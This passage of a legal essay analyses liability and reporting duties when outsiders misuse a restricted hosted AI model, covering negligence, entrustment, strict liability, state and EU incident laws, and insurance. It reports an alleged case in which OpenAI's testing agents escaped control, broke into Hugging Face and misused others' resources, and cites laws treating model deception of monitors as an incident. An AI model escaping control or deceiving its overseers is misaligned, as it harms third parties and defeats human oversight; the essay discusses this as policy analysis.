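When a precaution only reduces the risk, P is the size of the reduction. Suppose a second check on every vendor's login would cost $2 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a $500 million loss by one percentage point. The check is worth 0.01 × $500 million, or $5 million a year, so omitting it is careless. It would be worth its cost at any reduction above 0.4 percentage points. But nobody has measured the reduction, and each side can find an expert whose estimate suits it.

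A developer can't escape liability just by showing that its competitors were equally lax. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand held the owners of two tugs liable for losing barges in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, even though most tug owners didn't supply radios. A court could likewise find that the whole AI industry required too little of its vendors.

It is harder to say whether the developer owed the hospital a duty at all, because people generally have no legal duty to protect strangers from criminals. Courts make exceptions, especially when the defendant increased the danger or controlled the place where the crime happened. In 1970 a federal appeals court in Washington held a landlord liable after an intruder assaulted a tenant in a hallway, because the landlord knew of earlier crimes there and the tenants couldn't secure the halls themselves. But in *Hamilton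 v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court refused to hold gun makers liable to people shot with illegally obtained handguns, because too many people stood between the makers and the shootings, and the makers had too little control over them.

Like the gun makers, the developer of a hosted model has no contract with the victim. But it can watch the model being used and shut off a login, which a gun maker can't do with a pistol. The argument from control that defeated much of NSO's defence would therefore help the hospital.

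The hospital also has to prove that it would have escaped the attack if the developer had been careful. In April the developer would have had trouble arguing that the attacker could have used something else. By late November a skilled attacker could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had matched Mythos 5 in several tests, so that argument would be much stronger. A substitute therefore weakens both a victim's claim and the case for restriction. A court can order the developer to hand over the logs that would show which model the attacker used, but only if the hospital already knows enough to sue.

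Courts readily compensate death, injury and damaged property, but most are reluctant to compensate a stranger for purely financial loss. In 2019 California's Supreme Court rejected negligence claims by businesses that had lost customers when a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes. The family of a patient who died might therefore have a better claim than a hospital that lost $10 million on cancelled operations. The hospital could argue that the attack damaged its property by destroying its records, but courts disagree about whether data counts as property.

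The vendor faces the same tests. The developer doesn't automatically answer for the vendor's carelessness, because the law usually makes employers liable for their employees but not for independent contractors. Exceptions apply when the work is especially dangerous, or when the employer was itself careless in choosing or supervising the contractor. A developer that let vendors do all the vetting could be accused of that kind of carelessness.

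### Negligent entrustment

Someone who lends a car to a friend they know is drunk is liable if the friend runs somebody over. The legal claim is negligent entrustment, which means giving a dangerous thing to someone the giver knows, or has reason to know, is likely to misuse it. It fits misuse by someone the developer gave access to better than misuse by someone who broke in. Suppose a developer approves a testing firm, and the firm then uses the model to rob a clinic. The clinic has a fairly good case if the developer knew that the firm's founder had a conviction for extortion, but almost none if the developer checked and found nothing.

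A developer can also acquire the knowledge later. If it keeps serving the firm after several alerts, it resembles someone who lends the car again the following night.

The claim is much weaker against a developer when outsiders reach its model, because the developer never entrusted anything to them. The contractor entrusted them with access, as the vendor had entrusted the contractor. The rule also developed around physical objects, and a hosted model never leaves the developer's computers. A judge might extend the rule, reasoning that access is what makes the model dangerous, or might treat the matter as ordinary negligence.

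### California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in

The closest test of foreseeability so far is California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026 after OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face during testing in July. No outsider had gained access to a restricted model, so the case will not decide who pays when one does.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had got out and were misusing other people's resources. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it did not learn that it had lost control until Hugging Face told it days later, and it told the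 Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

California relies on its unfair competition law and on public nuisance, a claim that someone is unreasonably interfering with rights the whole public shares. Unlike Hugging Face in a negligence suit, the state does not have to prove that OpenAI owed Hugging Face a duty. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem every major laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

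That reply works better as an objection about fairness than as a legal defence, because if every laboratory knew that agents might escape, it is harder to argue that OpenAI couldn't have foreseen an escape. But the legal complaint contains only allegations, and a court may find that OpenAI foresaw the danger and took reasonable precautions against it.

The hospital's case would be harder in one respect, because an outsider who steals a login makes a free choice, whereas in July no criminal came between OpenAI's decisions and the break-in. The allegation about missed warning signs would be easier to reuse. If the developer's logs recorded a stranger's activity for two weeks and nobody checked them, the hospital could argue much as California does.

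### Does a public warning become evidence?

California also points out that OpenAI itself had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. A hospital could quote Anthropic's April announcement against the company in the same way. A company that has called its model too dangerous for general release can hardly deny knowing what a criminal might do with it. In Hand's terms, it has conceded that L is large, and perhaps P as well. A vendor or recipient that read the announcement can't easily plead ignorance either.

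The announcement hurts the developer less than it seems to, because restricting access is also evidence of care. A lawyer might well advise the next company to say less, since the developer seems to be punished for being honest, but silence is no defence. Negligence depends on what a reasonable company should have known, and the hospital's lawyers can demand the company's internal test results. A company that had found the same abilities and hidden them would look far worse to a jury.

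A developer does better in court if it never tests for dangerous abilities, because victims then have no test results to demand. It is better to require every large developer to test and report, so that the careful ones don't stand out, than to keep published risk reports out of evidence. American courts already give repairs a similar protection, since a victim generally can't use repairs made after an accident to prove that the owner had been careless before it. But protecting risk reports this way would deprive victims of some of their best evidence.

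### Strict liability

Under strict liability, the hospital would not have to prove carelessness. Filan (2024), in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, interviewed the law professor who is the proposal's best-known advocate. Weil's research summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, identifies two main faults in current American law. Victims have to prove negligence, and the law sharply limits punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss.

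In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier AI with blasting and with keeping a tiger. The law calls such activities "abnormally dangerous" because they are uncommon and can do great harm even when people are careful. Anyone who engages in them must pay for the resulting harm, however careful they were. Weil would classify training and deploying frontier models the same way. Developers would then have a reason to take every precaution worth its cost, including those a jury would never have thought to ask about.

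This comparison is more complicated when criminals cause the harm. In a 1978 Alaskan case, thieves stole explosives from a storage site and then blew it up to hide the theft, damaging buildings up to about two miles away. The state's Supreme Court still held the companies responsible for the site strictly liable, because explosions were the danger that justified strict liability. A developer could answer that the thieves set off the explosives where they were stored, whereas an outsider uses the model to attack a hospital somewhere else. The hospital could reply that the developer restricted the model because of the danger of criminal hacking.

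Strict liability could also discourage useful releases. When a recipient uses a model to fix a web browser, millions of people benefit but pay the model's developer nothing. A developer that has to pay for all the harm its model does, but earns only a fraction of the value it creates, may withhold the model from defenders who should have it. This is a serious objection to applying the rule to defensive tools alone, though a government could offset the disincentive by paying for the public benefit.

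Some disasters would cost more than any company could pay. Weil would use punitive damages to make developers account for these uninsurable risks beforehand. Suppose that weak checks on vendors create an expected uninsurable loss of $100 million a year and also cause two ordinary incidents a year. Adding $50 million to the award for each incident would make the developer bear the full $100 million. But the developer could avoid paying by preventing the two incidents, which serve as warnings, and leaving the larger danger untouched. Weil accepts that liability might have this effect. He would therefore allow punitive damages only where the most cost-effective way to prevent the ordinary harm would also reduce the uninsurable risk. A judge would need a good deal of technical evidence to apply that test.

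Scholars also disagree about how large a role liability should play. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung see it mostly as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives, while Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that it should be the main way to govern AI. The first view is more persuasive for access failures, because a lawsuit starts after the harm and depends on the victim discovering which model the attacker used.

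A court may soon have to consider strict liability for a public AI chatbot. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida pleads it alongside negligence and public nuisance. The Florida Attorney General also seeks to hold Altman personally liable. Because the chatbot is public, the case would offer little guidance on restricted models even if Florida won.

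### What developers must report

Legislators have written several laws for large AI developers, but these do surprisingly little about strangers using a hosted model. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, makes a developer report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

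1. unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changing or stealing them, if someone dies or suffers bodily injury as a result;
2. harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come to pass;
3. loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
4. deception by a model to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The outsiders' access to Mythos Preview in April fits none of them. They used the model without taking its weights, and nobody reported an injury. Users of a hosted model never see its weights, though one could argue that they still have "access" to them.

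Suppose instead that an outsider uses the model to attack a hospital and a patient dies. The first category still doesn't apply, because it requires access to the weights. The second requires death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Even a disaster on that scale might not qualify, because the law counts a cyberattack only if the model acted with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The developer might therefore have to report an attack that the model carried out unsupervised, but not one that an intruder directed step by step. The third category is the most likely to apply, because the law doesn't define "loss of control" and a regulator could say that a developer loses control of a model when outsiders use it. However, the phrase more naturally means a model that has escaped human direction.

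The final text of New York's RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate (2026), and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* define these incidents the same way. The EU's AI Act defines them more broadly. It requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents, which include a death, serious harm to property, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, even if the AI system led to them only indirectly. A voluntary code that Anthropic and OpenAI have signed adds reporting deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

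| Law | Time to report | Unauthorised hosted use, no harm | Unauthorised hosted use, one patient dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days | No | Probably not |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 72 hours | No | Probably not |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | 72 hours | No | Probably not |
| EU AI Act | Without undue delay | Not under the Act; arguably under the code | Probably, if the Act covers the model |

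The EU's duties for AI developers apply to models that a company puts on the European market. A developer that gave a model only to American organisations might not have to report to the EU, even if an outsider used the model to attack a hospital in Lyon.

The security duties have a similar gap. All three state laws require large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer, but not how they keep unauthorised users off a hosted service. The AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, and the European code expressly mentions unauthorised access.

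A developer could still break an American law indirectly. Each state requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so a company whose framework promised vendor checks would face a penalty if it failed to carry them out. Each also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. A restricted release counts as deployment because it makes the model available to third parties, so the developer must publish a transparency report even if only fifty organisations get the model. Sharing a model with vendors who only help to develop or evaluate it does not count.

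Penalties in California reach $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for violations after the first. The EU can fine a developer 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee calls the approach of SB 53, California's law, "very light-touch". LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the state's emergency office lacks clear powers to make companies change their behaviour.

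Illinois goes further than the other two states by requiring an independent audit every year. The audits begin on 1 January 2028, the date Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives for the start of the duty to publish a framework. An auditor could discover, before anyone is hurt, that a developer had ignored its own rules about vendors.

None of the three states gives victims a right to sue for a breach of these laws, but all three preserve other legal remedies, so the hospital could still bring a negligence claim. New York's law also allows a developer to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. The incident reports won't help the hospital much, because all three states exempt them from public-records laws and publish only anonymised summaries.

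New York could close the reporting gap most easily. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains that the governor signed the act in March after negotiating the final version with lawmakers. The act lets the office in charge consider further reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency. The office could use this power to ask for a report whenever an unauthorised person uses a model that its developer is withholding from the public. There would be few such reports, and developers couldn't fairly call the information trivial after announcing that the model was too dangerous to release.

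### Contracts move losses but don't bind victims

A developer and a recipient can agree in advance how to share a loss. Their contract might make the recipient reimburse the developer for any claim that arises from the recipient's use of the model, and limit what the developer owes the recipient if the service fails. These terms can be sensible, since the recipient is better able to control its own staff.

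A promise by one company to reimburse another doesn't affect the hospital, which didn't sign the agreement. Suppose a court finds the developer and a testing firm both liable for $10 million, and lets the hospital collect the full amount from either. The firm had promised to reimburse the developer but has only $1 million. If the hospital collects from the developer, the developer can recover only $1 million from the firm and loses the other $9 million.

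A developer can write its contracts to help victims, for example by requiring each recipient to carry insurance, keep its logs for a year and cooperate with anyone harmed through its login. Anthropic's requirement that recipients meet its security standards is a modest step in this direction. But a developer negotiating with a large bank also wants the bank's business, and a potential victim, such as a hospital, isn't there to argue for better terms.

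### How governments escape

If a government agency loses control of a restricted model, the hospital will find it much harder to sue. The US government can't be sued without its consent. The Federal Tort Claims Act gives that consent for many kinds of negligence, with large exceptions:

- It excludes decisions that involve policy judgement. Choosing trusted partners would probably qualify, but breaking a specific, mandatory rule about guarding logins would not.
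- It excludes harm suffered abroad, even if the careless decision was made in the United States. British hospitals could not have used the Act to recover their WannaCry losses, however careless the NSA had been.
- It doesn't allow strict liability. The Supreme Court confirmed this in 1972, in a case about damage from a military aircraft's sonic boom.

The government can also ask a court to exclude evidence that would reveal state secrets, which might end a case about a classified use of Mythos before it properly began.

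Foreign governments have their own immunity in American courts. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a suit by an American who accused Ethiopia of infecting his computer in Maryland with spyware. The court found Ethiopia immune because part of the alleged wrong took place abroad. This immunity is why victims of a government's misuse may sue the supplier instead.

The Administrative Procedure Act normally lets companies ask a court to strike down an agency's decision as arbitrary, but Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the Act in 2018. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June, the company and its customers could therefore argue only that the department had violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded its powers. Those claims are harder to win than a claim that officials misread the evidence.

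The state AI laws also exclude the federal government's lawful activity from the definition of catastrophic risk, and California's law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. There are good reasons to limit lawsuits that challenge national security decisions, but they don't justify leaving victims uncompensated. Congress could pay victims without letting a court examine the secret decision.

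### Insurance, a fund or joint liability

A victim may go uncompensated because the party at fault has no money, nobody can prove fault, or nobody can identify the model. Three common proposals address different parts of this problem.

Compulsory insurance mainly addresses the risk that a developer can't pay for the harm it causes. The abstract of *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) lists it among the changes that would need legislation. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* describes a version in which the required coverage rises with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. A good insurer would also charge careful developers less. If premiums followed risk exactly, the $2 million safeguard in the Hand example would lower the developer's premium by about $5 million, so the developer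 would buy the safeguard without waiting for a lawsuit.

Insurers can't yet price this risk well, however, because they have seen so few access failures. One leaked model could also produce thousands of claims at once, which insurers particularly dislike, and many cyber policies exclude state-backed attacks. The way the United States insures nuclear power offers a partial solution. Each reactor site carries about $500 million of private insurance, and the whole industry shares larger losses up to a total of more than $16 billion. In return, Congress capped the industry's liability, so the public bears the risk of losses above the cap.

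A compensation fund, which needs no proof of fault, could pay even when nobody can tell which restricted model the attacker used. Since 1988 the United States has compensated people injured by certain vaccines from a fund financed by a small tax on each dose. A fund for AI attacks would help the hospital most if it paid quickly and covered financial losses that courts won't. But as well as making its members less careful, a fund can let the facts stay buried, because a hospital that gets its money without suing has no reason to demand the developer's logs. The fund should therefore investigate claims and recover money from whoever was at fault. (Weil's proposal to divert part of punitive damages into an "AI safety fund" has a different purpose, since it would not mainly compensate victims.)

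Under joint liability, a victim can collect the whole award from any party at fault, which must then pursue the others for their shares. In California, negligent defendants share joint liability for economic losses such as medical bills and lost earnings, but each pays only its own share for grief and suffering. Suppose a patient's family wins $2 million for economic losses and $3 million for grief and suffering. If the developer is 10% at fault and nobody else can pay, it owes the whole $2 million plus 10% of the $3 million, or $2.3 million. Under full joint liability, it would owe $5 million.

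Joint liability needs no new agency and gives the developer a strong reason to supervise its vendors. But it is hard on a party that was only slightly at fault, and it would make developers prefer recipients who could reimburse them. This would add to the advantage a bank already has over a hospital network with two security staff. A developer that paid for poorer recipients' insurance would have less reason to turn them away.

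Joint liability for economic losses is probably the best place to start, backed by compulsory insurance so that payment doesn't depend on finding one rich defendant. A fund best suits attacks that nobody can trace and losses too large to insure. It is also the only one of the three that could easily include the government. If officials help choose who gets a restricted model, Congress could have the government pay into the fund alongside the developers, and victims could then collect without first overcoming its immunity.
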